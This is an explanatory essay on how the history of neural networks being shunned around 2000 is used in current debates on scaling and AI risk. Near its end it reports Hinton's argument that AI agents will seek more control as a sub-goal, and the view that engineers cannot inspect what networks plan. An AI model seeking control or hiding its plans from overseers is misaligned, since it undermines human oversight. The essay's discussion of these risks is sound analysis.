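# The exclusion of neural networks as an argument in debates about AI

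## What happened to neural networks, and how it became an argument

Neural networks underlie almost all of today's best-known AI systems. Around 2000, they were out of favour with the leading researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples. Papers about them had trouble getting into the main conferences, and many students and departments avoided them. From about 2012, neural networks overtook rival methods in one application after another. People have since used the "exclusion story", in which leading researchers and conferences shut neural networks out and were then proved wrong, as evidence in debates about other subjects.

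Supporters of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that training larger networks with more data and computation is enough to produce general intelligence, cite the story of neural networks' exclusion against people who expect progress to stall. People who warn of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, cite it against researchers who dismiss the warning. Critics of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained on very large amounts of text that underlie systems such as ChatGPT, cite it against a mainstream that neural network researchers now lead. Each group uses the story to challenge an expert consensus, the view that most qualified people in a field hold at a given time. But these groups disagree with one another, so the story cannot prove all of them right.

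### Neural networks, symbolic AI and kernel methods

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. *Neurons Spike Back*, a social history of the field by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), credits the first model of this sort to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who proposed it in 1943. Training sets the connection strengths. The program compares the network's answer for an example with the correct answer, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error. The program then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. Deep learning is the training of networks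 with many layers of units.

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and logical rules. A symbolic program for diagnosis might contain a rule to look for an infection if the patient has a fever. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infectious blood diseases, had 600 rules. Somebody had to get this knowledge from specialists and write it down.

Kernel methods also learn from examples, which makes them much closer to neural networks than to symbolic AI. The researcher picks a formula, called the kernel, that measures how similar two examples are. To classify a new image, the program compares it with stored training images, multiplies each similarity score by a learned weight, and adds the results. In the best-known kernel method, the support vector machine (SVM), training places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Many machine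 learning researchers preferred SVMs around 2000, partly because SVM training is mathematically guaranteed to find the best available weights, which nobody could promise for a neural network.

### Why two conferences matter

The exclusion story is mostly about NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (now NeurIPS), and to a lesser degree about ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Machine learning researchers publish their main results more at yearly conferences than in journals, and these two have long been among the most prestigious. A doctoral student with papers there has a good chance of getting an academic post or a laboratory job, either of which is harder to get without them.

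In *A Rejected Paper Is Not The End*, Braun (2010) advised students that a NIPS reviewer typically got about eight papers and read them in two or three days, on top of other work. He warned that if an idea did not fit an existing framework, the reviewer would probably fail to follow it and play safe. Unfashionable work can lose out this way without anyone holding a grudge against it, and so can any unfamiliar idea, good or bad.

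### From favour to disfavour and back

Neural networks had already fallen out of favour once, after a wave of enthusiasm around 1960. They recovered in the mid-1980s, when several researchers showed that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections. Geoffrey Hinton, one of those researchers, told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he and his colleagues had believed they had solved everything. By the early 1990s companies were trying to make money from neural networks. Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in deep learning, told a Montreal panel that there was a good deal of hype in those years, according to a write-up by RE•WORK, the event's organiser.

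Interest in neural networks then declined, and IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning* puts the lean period between the mid-1990s and the late 2000s. Neural networks lost standing among researchers but remained useful. Yann LeCun had by then already built networks that could read handwriting, and many American banks processed cheques with systems based on his approach.

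Neural networks returned gradually. Hinton coined the term "deep learning" in 2006, according to Cardon and colleagues. In 2009 two of his students got slightly better results than the established technology on one component of speech recognition, and the speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google switched to their approach. ICML 2011 had four separate sessions on neural networks. A blog post from that summer, *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), said this was probably a comeback and noted that people were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural". The blogger was not a neutral observer, having their own network to report on.

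ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly competition, convinced outsiders. Contestants received 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and a program got an image wrong if the right label was not among its five best guesses. Hinton recalled that the best systems in 2012 had levelled off at about 25% errors. He and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a deep network that ran on two graphics processors in Krizhevsky's bedroom, and got 15 or 16%. A computer vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered the figures as 27% and 17%. In both accounts the gap was about ten points, while a fraction of a point separated the next three entries.

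The people who lost that day were computer vision specialists who had spent years designing by hand the image features their programs looked for. Hinton named Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman as his most vigorous opponents, and said that both conceded after seeing the result. Within about a year, Zisserman's group was building better networks than Hinton's. Part of the field gave up its earlier judgement very fast once a decisive test was available.

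### The evidence of exclusion

The best-known written evidence of this disfavour is in the introduction to *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a practical paper on handwriting presented at ICDAR, a document analysis conference, in 2003. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote there that neural networks had been out of favour for five years, and that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS had pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was "negatively correlated with acceptance". The correlation was positive for support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods (the last two are ways of reasoning with probabilities).

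This is good evidence that the organisers had noticed a pattern and that people in the field talked about it, but much weaker evidence of prejudice. Simard and colleagues were repeating somebody else's observation three years later, without a figure or a reference. A negative correlation would appear if reviewers disliked the topic, but also if the papers that still carried the old label were worse on average because strong researchers had moved on or had learned to call their work something else. A lower acceptance rate also would not show that neural network papers were banned.

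Simard and two colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, trained networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits with 10,000 more for testing. They randomly stretched and warped the training images to imitate the unsteadiness of a hand, and used a convolutional network, which applies the same small group of connections to every patch of an image. Its error rate was 0.4%, the lowest they knew of. The best support vector machine in their comparison had an error rate of 0.6%, but it had learned from images with simpler distortions (shifts, rotations, slants), and their own network also scored 0.6% when trained with distortions of that kind. So in 2003 a neural network could match or slightly beat the favoured method on this task, which gave readers no great reason to switch. Simard and colleagues attributed the slowdown in research to neural networks' reputation for being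 difficult, citing a belief that training one took "arcane black magic".

First-hand accounts are harsher. In a history of deep learning on the website Deep Dojo, Bengio recalled that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to pressure his students to work on neural networks because they were afraid of rejection. He said some rejections did come, for bad reasons along the lines of "We don't do neural nets anymore." Hinton told Mitchell that as late as 2012 or 2013 his department at Toronto refused to hire Russ Salakhutdinov, one of his best former students. The department's large AI group told Hinton that he already had several people in neural networks and that this was his quota.

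Other anecdotes are weaker evidence than they seem. At the Montreal panel, Hinton described a paper from 2008 or 2009 that used grids of numbers to represent concepts and the relations between them. It received scores of 2, 2 and 3 out of 10. He now sees it as an early form of a technique that is standard in language models. But he also said that it cited almost nobody except himself, and that a psychology journal rejected it because it would not interest their readers, though the editors called it amazing if they had understood it correctly. Reviewers may have disliked it for being strange. Strange papers about other methods were rejected too. The blog that carried the post on ICML 2011 also published a protest by three researchers after ICML rejected their learning method, which was not a neural network, for reasons they considered weak or false.

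Almost all of this testimony comes from people whose ideas eventually succeeded. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and interviewers have been asking them about the bad years ever since. People whose rejected ideas stayed rejected are not asked about them, so the testimony suffers from survivorship bias. Retelling also simplifies the story. Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* says all three remained dedicated to neural networks through the sceptical years. But LeCun, who worked for Facebook, said in an interview described in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that he stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002. He spent part of that time on an image compression format, though he still believed that neural networks would be vindicated.

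Pascal Fua, a computer vision researcher, offers a rarer account, from someone who was not among the believers. He told RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* (2020), a conference magazine, that when he began his doctorate he heard that neural networks did not work and that he should not touch them. He took the advice and still knew very little about them in 2012, so reviewers never had to reject a neural network paper from him. If his experience was common, conference acceptance figures understate how thoroughly the field had turned away from neural networks, because they don't count the papers researchers never wrote.

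### Two groups of doubters

Many versions of the story run together two sets of people who rejected neural networks at different times and on different grounds.

Symbolic AI researchers were the first to dismiss neural networks. Hinton met them as a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972, and described them to Galanos (2024) for an oral history of AI at the university. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks but gave them up at about the time Hinton arrived, won over by Terry Winograd's program that followed English instructions about toy blocks. Fellow students told Hinton that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved neural networks to be nonsense. In a 1969 book, Minsky and Papert had shown that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot compute certain simple things, such as whether two inputs are the same, but their proof did not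 cover deeper networks. Colleagues also objected that a neural network could not do recursion, where a procedure calls itself, which they considered the essence of intelligence. In 1973 Hinton built one that could, but his audience wondered why anyone would bother when an ordinary programming language did it so easily.

The researchers who doubted neural networks around 2000 worked in statistical learning. They agreed that machines should learn from data, and used kernel methods and probabilistic models to do it. Cardon and colleagues mapped which authors are cited together in some 27,000 publications on artificial intelligence, and found that the hundred most cited fell into two clusters. Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of the support vector machine, was in the same cluster as Hinton and LeCun, while Minsky and the other founders of symbolic AI were in the other. The study also found that from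 the mid-1990s, work on neural networks clearly outweighed work on symbolic AI across the scientific literature. At about the same time, neural networks began to lose out to other statistical learning methods.

*A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a popular account of the debate, presents more than half a century of animosity as a fight between symbolists and connectionists (an older name for neural network researchers). It also matters when the reported "taboo" on neural networks applied. According to Communications of the ACM, LeCun has said that Hinton wrote an early paper in coded language to get around a taboo, but LeCun read that paper before he met Hinton, and so before the mid-1980s revival had ended. Even Hinton may blur the line between symbolic AI and other critics of neural networks. He told Galanos that the fear of "local optima", in which training gets stuck on a mediocre solution,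 was a myth that survived for years in symbolic AI, whereas Cardon and colleagues describe a long dispute over much the same point with supporters of SVMs.

Treating the two groups as one makes the error look cruder and longer-lasting than it was. The charge that experts denied for forty years that machines could learn is false of the people who reviewed for NIPS in 2000, who favored a learning method other than neural networks.

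### The argument and its three conclusions

The step from history to argument is easy to take, and Hinton took it himself in Montreal when someone asked what advice he had for young researchers. If you have a strong intuition that an idea is good and everyone else says no, he told them, take that as a hint that the idea is original. Written out in full, the argument that people now build on the exclusion story runs roughly like this:

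1. Around 2000, leading machine learning researchers judged neural networks unpromising and gave them little room at the main conferences.
2. That judgement was wrong, as results since 2012 have shown.
3. The mistake came from something lasting in the way the field judges ideas, such as fashion or the caution of hurried reviewers, and not merely from evidence that was missing then and is available now.
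4. On some disputed question today, most of the field again holds one view and gives little room to another, and the same causes are at work.

From here people go to three different places, often without noticing which.

- **Distrust the consensus.** The majority view on today's question deserves less weight than the expertise behind it would normally earn.
- **Trust the people once excluded.** Those who defended neural networks when it was unpopular deserve extra weight when they speak on today's question.
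- **Take a neglected idea more seriously.** An idea that gets little funding, publication or attention, because most of the field thinks it unpromising, deserves a closer look than it is getting.

The case for distrusting the consensus depends on all four premises and on how often the majority has been wrong in comparable cases. One famous mistake is weak evidence without this base rate. Even when there is good reason to distrust the majority, any particular dissenter may still be wrong.

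The argument for trusting the people who were once excluded depends on their individual judgement. They must have been right about neural networks because they saw something others missed, not because they were lucky, and the judgement that made them right about how to train a network must also apply to what AI will do to the world. If so, the argument could hold even if premise 3 failed and the reviewers of 2000 had reasoned well.

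The most modest request is to take a neglected idea more seriously. Philosophers of science distinguish pursuit, which means judging an idea worth working on, from acceptance, which means judging it true. This request concerns only pursuit, as did Hinton's advice in Montreal about what to work on. Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, had acted on the same distinction when he and Hinton were colleagues at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Hinton told Galanos that Newell did not believe in neural networks at all, but thought it was good that the university had one person working on them in case they eventually worked.

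## Supporters of scaling: the doubters were wrong before

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from the internet, but it could also do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and pick up a new task from a few typed examples, with no further training. Most researchers were unimpressed, and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, thought they were repeating an old mistake. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is probably the fullest attempt to argue for scaling from the history of neural networks.

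Supporters of scaling tend to make two arguments without separating them, and Branwen's essay contains both. The first is that experts who doubted neural networks were wrong, so experts who now doubt scaling deserve less trust. The second is that neural networks did badly while they lacked computation and data and improved when they got them, so more of both should improve them further.

### The believers of 2010

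Branwen writes that in 2010 everyone who genuinely believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and that three of them were founding the AI company DeepMind. He says the rest of the field dismissed them as deluded fanatics. His list of believers includes Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the winning ImageNet network of 2012, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Looking back, Branwen was shocked by how predictable it had all been for anyone who listened to the right people.

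Moravec is his best example, because Moravec published a numerical forecast. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing and concluded that a machine of that power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

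Moravec also explained why AI had disappointed people so far. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs kept running at about a million instructions per second because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Many experienced researchers scoffed at his dates and suggested a few centuries instead. Branwen points out that the two graphics processors behind the ImageNet result had a list price of $500 each, and the whole computer cost perhaps $1,500. Deep learning took off at roughly the price at which Moravec had said AI would.

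Moravec's forecast was good, but it was about hardware. He expected learning to matter more as computers grew, yet his examples of progress included a program that proved theorems and Deep Blue, a chess machine that examined 200 million positions a second. A reader in 1998 would have found no reason in the article to choose neural networks over support vector machines.

Moravec also made other forecasts. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he thought that electronics could close the gap with the brain in ten years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) explained that his early dates assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. By the mid-1980s he had stopped hoping for one and relied only on the trend in falling prices, which gave him a date of 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the computing power needed rose a hundredfold between 1974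 and the late 1990s, but the expected date for an affordable machine barely moved after the mid-1980s, partly because prices fell faster than he had assumed. His record is therefore better than his missed dates suggest, though not as good as the 1998 article alone makes it look.

### "Authority without accountability"

Branwen is harshest about the people who said that deep learning would not get far. He writes that in 2014, 2015 and 2016, eminent researchers calmly explained why the excitement was excessive and brute force could not work. They were wrong, and he knew of few who had admitted it or asked themselves why. He compares their tone to that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article that advised readers not to worry about an atomic bomb, although the British bomb project had already begun. He complains that such authorities never give a number that could be proved wrong and cannot say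 what fact would change their minds.

He then goes a step further. Experts' comments on AI risk are "meaningless", he says, because experts would make the same public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. This is a claim about evidence, and probability theory makes it precise. When an expert says there is nothing to worry about, a listener should update like this:

odds of danger after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if there is danger ÷ chance of the statement if there is none)

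If experts would offer the same reassurance either way, the fraction equals one and the listener should not change their belief. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts sunshine every day gives no information about tomorrow's weather, even if the forecast is right.

The logic is sound, but it only removes a reason for comfort and gives no reason to believe in the danger. The premise is also very strong, since the fraction equals one only if the experts' statements don't depend on the facts at all. Branwen doesn't count how many forecasts experts made or how many of them failed, and some well-known doubters did change their minds when the facts changed, as Malik and Zisserman did after ImageNet. A poor record is a reason to give experts' reassurance less weight than their credentials suggest, but it isn't enough to show that the reassurance should have no weight.

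Branwen's own history also counts against the charge. When he first became interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, he was highly sceptical of people who believed in scale and thought their reasoning resembled numerology. "I was wrong and they were right," he writes. But he still thinks one of his reasons was correct at the time, namely that nobody had a general algorithm that would improve simply with more computation. He had no reputation to protect and made an honest mistake on the evidence he had. Some of the eminent doubters may also have made honest mistakes.

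In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), and in notes he added later, Branwen marks his own predictions, which he accuses the experts of not doing. Some came true, but being right about scale did not make him reliable on related questions. He predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and ChatGPT proved him wrong within months. He expected the largest vision models to stop making errors on images subtly altered to cause them, without further research on the problem, but noted in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research plans, let alone start an arms race, but two years later several had built their own versions.

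Branwen's most useful contribution to the record argument is to ask anyone still certain that general intelligence is far off whether they made a written prediction of GPT-3's abilities, and which task and which number would change their mind. These are fair questions, and supporters of scaling should answer them too. As far as Branwen knew, nobody on either side had predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do.

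### Conviction, and a disagreement among the believers

In an interview that Branwen quotes, Sutskever said the field was slow because it had the ideas but lacked large amounts of labelled data and computation, and the conviction that the combination would work. Branwen makes a similar argument about OpenAI's rivals in 2020. Google and DeepMind had the money, the machines and the people, but he thinks they lacked the courage to bet on scale.

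An outsider learns little from a researcher's conviction, because people whose ideas fail have it too. But Sutskever's confidence followed a practical advance. He told Lex Fridman, in the podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, that he had expected backpropagation to work but was unsure whether there would be enough computation for a convincing result. He decided to attempt ImageNet once Alex Krizhevsky had written extremely fast code for training networks on graphics processors.

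Andrew Ng tells a similar story in his letter *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, from the end of 2024. Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, two members of his group at Stanford, had plotted the accuracy of a range of models against their size and found that the larger versions did better. Ng presented the graph in 2010 and says it was the main reason he founded the Google Brain research group with scaling as its first goal. He concludes that people should follow their convictions, especially if they have data to support them.

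In the same letter he recalls that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio advised him to work on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. He was recalling a conversation from some sixteen years earlier, in a letter about how well his own bet turned out, so the wording may be unfair to Bengio. But if the memory is roughly right, one of the three most celebrated victims in the exclusion story doubted scaling, which people now use the story to support.

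Bengio was not the only believer in neural networks who had reservations about scale. Branwen describes DeepMind in 2020 as holding a "weak" scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must discover the right algorithms one by one, as if rebuilding a brain in parts, and can then enlarge each part. On his account, OpenAI held the strong version, in which researchers need to find one design that works at any size, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear as the network grows. DeepMind's founders were among the few people in that conference room in 2010. Anyone who decides to trust the researchers the field once ignored must therefore still choose between their views about scale.

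### Why the mechanism argument can stand alone

Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, was a graduate student at Berkeley around 1981 when Hinton came to talk about neural networks. Norvig and his fellow students were excited and built one from scratch. It learned a toy problem, but when they gave it a real one, it had not reached an answer after a night and a full day. They gave up and went back to writing knowledge into programs by hand. Branwen, who quotes the story, estimates that their whole experiment used less computation than a single graphics processor from 2020 performs in a thousandth of a second.

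The students doubted the idea because they had tried it and it failed, not out of prejudice. They had no way of knowing that it would have worked on a much faster machine. Norvig mentions several improvements in training methods since then, but thinks the biggest difference was probably computing power.

By 2020 researchers could measure the effect of scale. They score a language model by its loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the next piece of text badly and falls as it improves. The formula that Branwen takes from OpenAI's work is:

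loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computation used in training, measured in units of a million billion operations per second sustained for a day. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more computation would reduce it to about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by roughly 10%, so progress is steady but takes much more computation at each step. Branwen had expected the curve to flatten by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had nearly twice that many and still followed the trend.

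A falling loss does not necessarily mean growing intelligence, and the link between them is the most speculative part of the argument. A model that guesses text one letter at a time improves quickly at first, by learning which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together. The remaining mistakes are rare and hard to correct. Avoiding them may require knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or that a character who died ten sentences ago cannot speak. Correcting one such mistake hardly changes the average loss, but a model that corrected all of them would have to do something very like understanding. Branwen says this reasoning never quite convinced him before GPT-3. It felt like a magic trick, since the training might need more text than exists, or the network might keep refining its surface knowledge without ever learning to correct the harder mistakes.

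This argument does not depend on what happened at NIPS. If the reviewers of 2000 had accepted every neural network paper they received, the networks of the time would still have lacked computing power, and the curve that OpenAI measured twenty years later would have had the same slope. A supporter of scaling could therefore still make this argument if the exclusion story were entirely false, though not the argument from the doubters' record.

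Other historical evidence for the mechanism depends little on the exclusion story. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation win in the end, by a large margin. Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it when its attempts succeed), drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built human knowledge of the task into their programs. This helped only for a while, and a simpler method with far more computation overtook them. In chess, the winning method was massive search through possible moves. In speech recognition, it was at first a statistical technique, the hidden Markov model, and only decades later deep learning.

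The losers in Sutton's history are people who put human knowledge into programs by hand. That describes symbolic AI researchers and the vision specialists who lost at ImageNet, but not the NIPS reviewers of 2000. Those reviewers were choosing between learning methods, so Sutton's lesson would have helped them much less.

The mechanism argument also has weaknesses. The curve predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. Branwen wrote that he didn't know what a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would be able to do, and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either. The supply of text is also finite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a strong believer in scaling, reports in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large public copy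 of the web contains only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed, and training on the same text again helps only up to a point. Aschenbrenner wrote that without something new, the approach would run out. Whether it does is a question for experiment, and how researchers treated each other in 2000 has no bearing on the answer.

### What people doubted then and what they doubt now

Aschenbrenner also writes that sceptics have claimed year after year that deep learning will not be able to do some particular thing, and have quickly been proved wrong. He concludes that "you should never bet against deep learning."

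Sceptics have doubted different claims at different times. Around 2000 they doubted that anyone could train neural networks well enough to compete with other methods. A single result could refute that, and the ImageNet result of 2012 more or less did. Many researchers now doubt the scaling hypothesis, which implies that nothing essential is missing. No single success can prove this hypothesis, and even a long run of successes is compatible with one missing ability that scale will never supply. A researcher can consistently accept that networks can compete and doubt that scaling is enough, as Yann LeCun does.

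A supporter of scaling can fairly answer that this skips the years in between. The experts whom Branwen criticises were writing in 2014 to 2016, when neural networks clearly worked. They doubted that the networks would keep improving as they grew, which is much closer to the present dispute. Any force the record argument has comes from these later doubters, not from the reviewers of 2000.

Aschenbrenner's strongest example, from this later period, is MATH, a set of difficult problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When it was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" said that making models bigger would be impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning if existing trends continued, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. In August 2021 professional forecasters predicted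 a range for the best score by June 2022, and the typical machine learning researcher was even more pessimistic. The best models solved about 50% by June 2022, above the forecasters' range, and over 90% by 2024.

The forecasts of slow progress were badly wrong, but it is less clear that the MATH creators were wrong about the need for new methods. Aschenbrenner gives much of the credit for progress in mathematics to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step instead of answering immediately. He thinks this can be worth more than a tenfold increase in computation. OpenAI later raised GPT-4's score on MATH from about 50% to 72% by improving the training that followed the model's initial training. Both are changes of method, which is roughly what the test's creators had said progress would take, though they expected it to take longer.

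The record supports giving considerably less weight to an expert's prediction that neural networks will not manage a particular task in the next few years, when the only reason given is that present models are bad at it. It is much weaker support for the claim that scaling is enough, and would be even if models eventually did well on every test that doubters name, as they did on MATH.

A table of record scores cannot establish whether scale alone is enough, because the AI systems in it differ in more than scale. Developers now add reinforcement learning, tools such as web browsers and the ability to run code, and forms of search in which a system proposes several solutions and criticises them. Aschenbrenner calls changes like these "unhobbling". He reports results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks where a model must act by itself over several steps. The basic version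 of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them, the version that OpenAI released on 20%, and the same underlying model with better training and tools on nearly 40%. These gains did not require a bigger base model. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to increase size, data and computation while keeping the method fixed, and see whether the missing abilities appeared.

Sutskever suggested another reason why test scores may mislead. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that the models did remarkably well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He guessed that companies take ideas for their reinforcement learning tasks from the tests because they want good results on release. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less impressive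 career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours.

In the same interview, Sutskever, who had called conviction the missing ingredient, said that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that research was now the bottleneck again. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because the models generalise far worse than people do. He had an interest in saying so, since he now runs a company that presents itself as a research company, and his remark, made in November 2025, is an opinion about a fast-moving field, not a finding. Still, a reader who trusts him because he was right in 2012 has to decide whether that trust extends to his recent doubts about scaling.

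Supporters of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning and search are ways of using more computation. Sutton would agree, since he names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Branwen never claimed that predicting text was the whole of intelligence. He called GPT-3 a big part of the picture, and in 2020 he already imagined a larger model inside a system that learns by reward and plans ahead. But this reply changes the hypothesis. If "scaling" covers any new method that benefits from more computation, almost everything that works counts as scaling, and the doubters who said that new methods would be needed were not wrong. Sutskever told Patel that he wouldn't even describe the recent work on reinforcement learning as scaling.

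## AI risk advocates: the field is dismissing a warning as it once dismissed neural networks

People who warn of existential risk mostly agree with supporters of scaling that AI will become far more capable. They use the exclusion story for a different purpose, to persuade people to consider a prediction that sounds outlandish. They and the journalists who interview them use it in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both rely on the same few sentences of history.

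AI risk advocates argue that the field of AI misjudged what became its most important method and may be misjudging that method's dangers too, so researchers who call extinction far-fetched have less authority than their titles suggest. They also argue that people should listen to Hinton and Bengio, who now warn of catastrophe, because the two defended neural networks when few others would and turned out to be right.

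The argument for discrediting today's doubters and the argument for crediting the messengers depend on different facts. The first requires that people who now doubt the danger share a fault with the people who rejected neural networks, and it would work just as well if Hinton had never warned anyone. The second depends on the messengers' own judgement, whatever excuses the people who rejected neural networks had.

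### What Hinton says and what his interviewers add

In January 2025 Meghna Chakrabarti interviewed Hinton for the American radio programme *On Point* (WBUR, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*). She promised listeners that she would ask him about the end of humanity later in the show. She first wanted to understand his work, because it "helps us take your potential predictions here with much greater seriousness". She then asked about the time when someone had called neural networks an unglamorous subfield.

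Hinton replied that most people in AI and computer science had thought neural networks were nonsense, "and they were wrong." They believed that a network starting with random connection strengths could never learn anything complicated, that such learning needed a lot of innate structure, and that logic rather than biology was the right model for intelligence.

Hinton's claim is about history, and it is true of the people he describes, the symbolic AI researchers he met as a student. He is not describing the statistical learning researchers who reviewed for NIPS in 2000. Chakrabarti made the link to extinction, and she did so before Hinton had talked about his career. Her version is also ambiguous. Listeners might trust Hinton more after hearing about his work because he obviously understands neural networks, which is the ordinary reason for trusting an expert. The exclusion story is relevant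 only if they also think he deserves extra trust because people once laughed at him.

Another interviewer did much the same a few weeks later, in a transcript that mathewaldred posted as *New Hinton Interview*. Hinton had argued that a useful AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) must be able to set its own sub-goals, and that it will soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. The interviewer asked whether these systems really think as people do. Hinton said they do. He said most people in AI had insisted that thought was applying rules to symbols, while "a few crazy people" said it was a big neural network, and that neural networks had turned out to reason much better than anything the symbolic researchers produced. The interviewer told him, "You are one of the crazy people proved right."

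Hinton uses the history here as evidence about minds. He argues that because neural networks won, they are the best available model of thinking, and that people should therefore take seriously the idea that an AI system can form aims. Someone can accept or reject each step without trusting Hinton. The interviewer, not Hinton, turned the history into a story about a man proved right.

Some accounts leave readers to draw the link between the warning about AI and the earlier dismissal of neural networks. MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech* (2023) described his fears and then said that neural networks had been a joke in the 1980s, but that Hinton wasn't convinced by the dominant view.

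In these interviews Hinton never says that the field is repeating its old mistake. He came closest when he told the BBC that a few years earlier most experts "thought it was just science fiction". *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI*, by the technology critic Paris Marx (2024), quotes the remark. Hinton was complaining about how experts treated the danger, and he didn't mention neural networks. Leaving the parallel implicit protects it from challenge, because nobody has to say which doubters of AI risk resemble the doubters of neural networks, or why being right about learning should make someone right about extinction.

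Crediting Hinton for his record has a further problem. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that GPT-4 had helped to convince him. In 2025, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he said that ten years earlier he hadn't believed AI would get this far. His change of mind speaks well of him, and he left Google partly so that he could talk about safety without worrying about its business. But his famous success was forecasting that networks could learn, and for most of the decades in which he was right about that, he did not expect the danger he now warns about to come so soon.

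### The people who warned first had doubted neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has been writing about the risk from superhuman AI since long before the subject was respectable. But he and most of the others who discussed it on LessWrong, an online forum, did not expect it to come from neural networks.

Branwen belonged to that circle and has described the mistake. He recalls that neural networks looked extremely far off in 2008, when even their strongest promoters had achieved little better than winning a contest on handwritten digits. He thinks the basic argument was obviously correct (human brains are neural networks, so neural networks must be able to produce general intelligence), but it could not be used to predict when they would. By his account, everyone who looked at the question got the timing wrong except Shane Legg, a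 co-founder of DeepMind. Even Legg was right partly for a bad reason, since he expected discoveries in neuroscience to guide AI research, and researchers have since abandoned most of the work that those discoveries inspired.

Anyone who wants to trust the warning because of who gave it therefore has trouble finding the right person. Yudkowsky warned early but misjudged neural networks, and Hinton, who was right about them, warned late. Branwen counts Dario Amodei among the believers in deep learning, but on Branwen's reading, Amodei seemed to think in 2013 that neural networks would tend not to have goals of their own, or that people could easily confine them to answering questions.

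Branwen replies on Yudkowsky's behalf that Yudkowsky was wrong about the timing but not the danger. Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. His main objection was that nobody could see inside them, so they would be much harder to make safe than a system designed from the start for mathematical analysis. Branwen thinks this is still true, and so does Yudkowsky. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them, and so cannot inspect what the networks plan.

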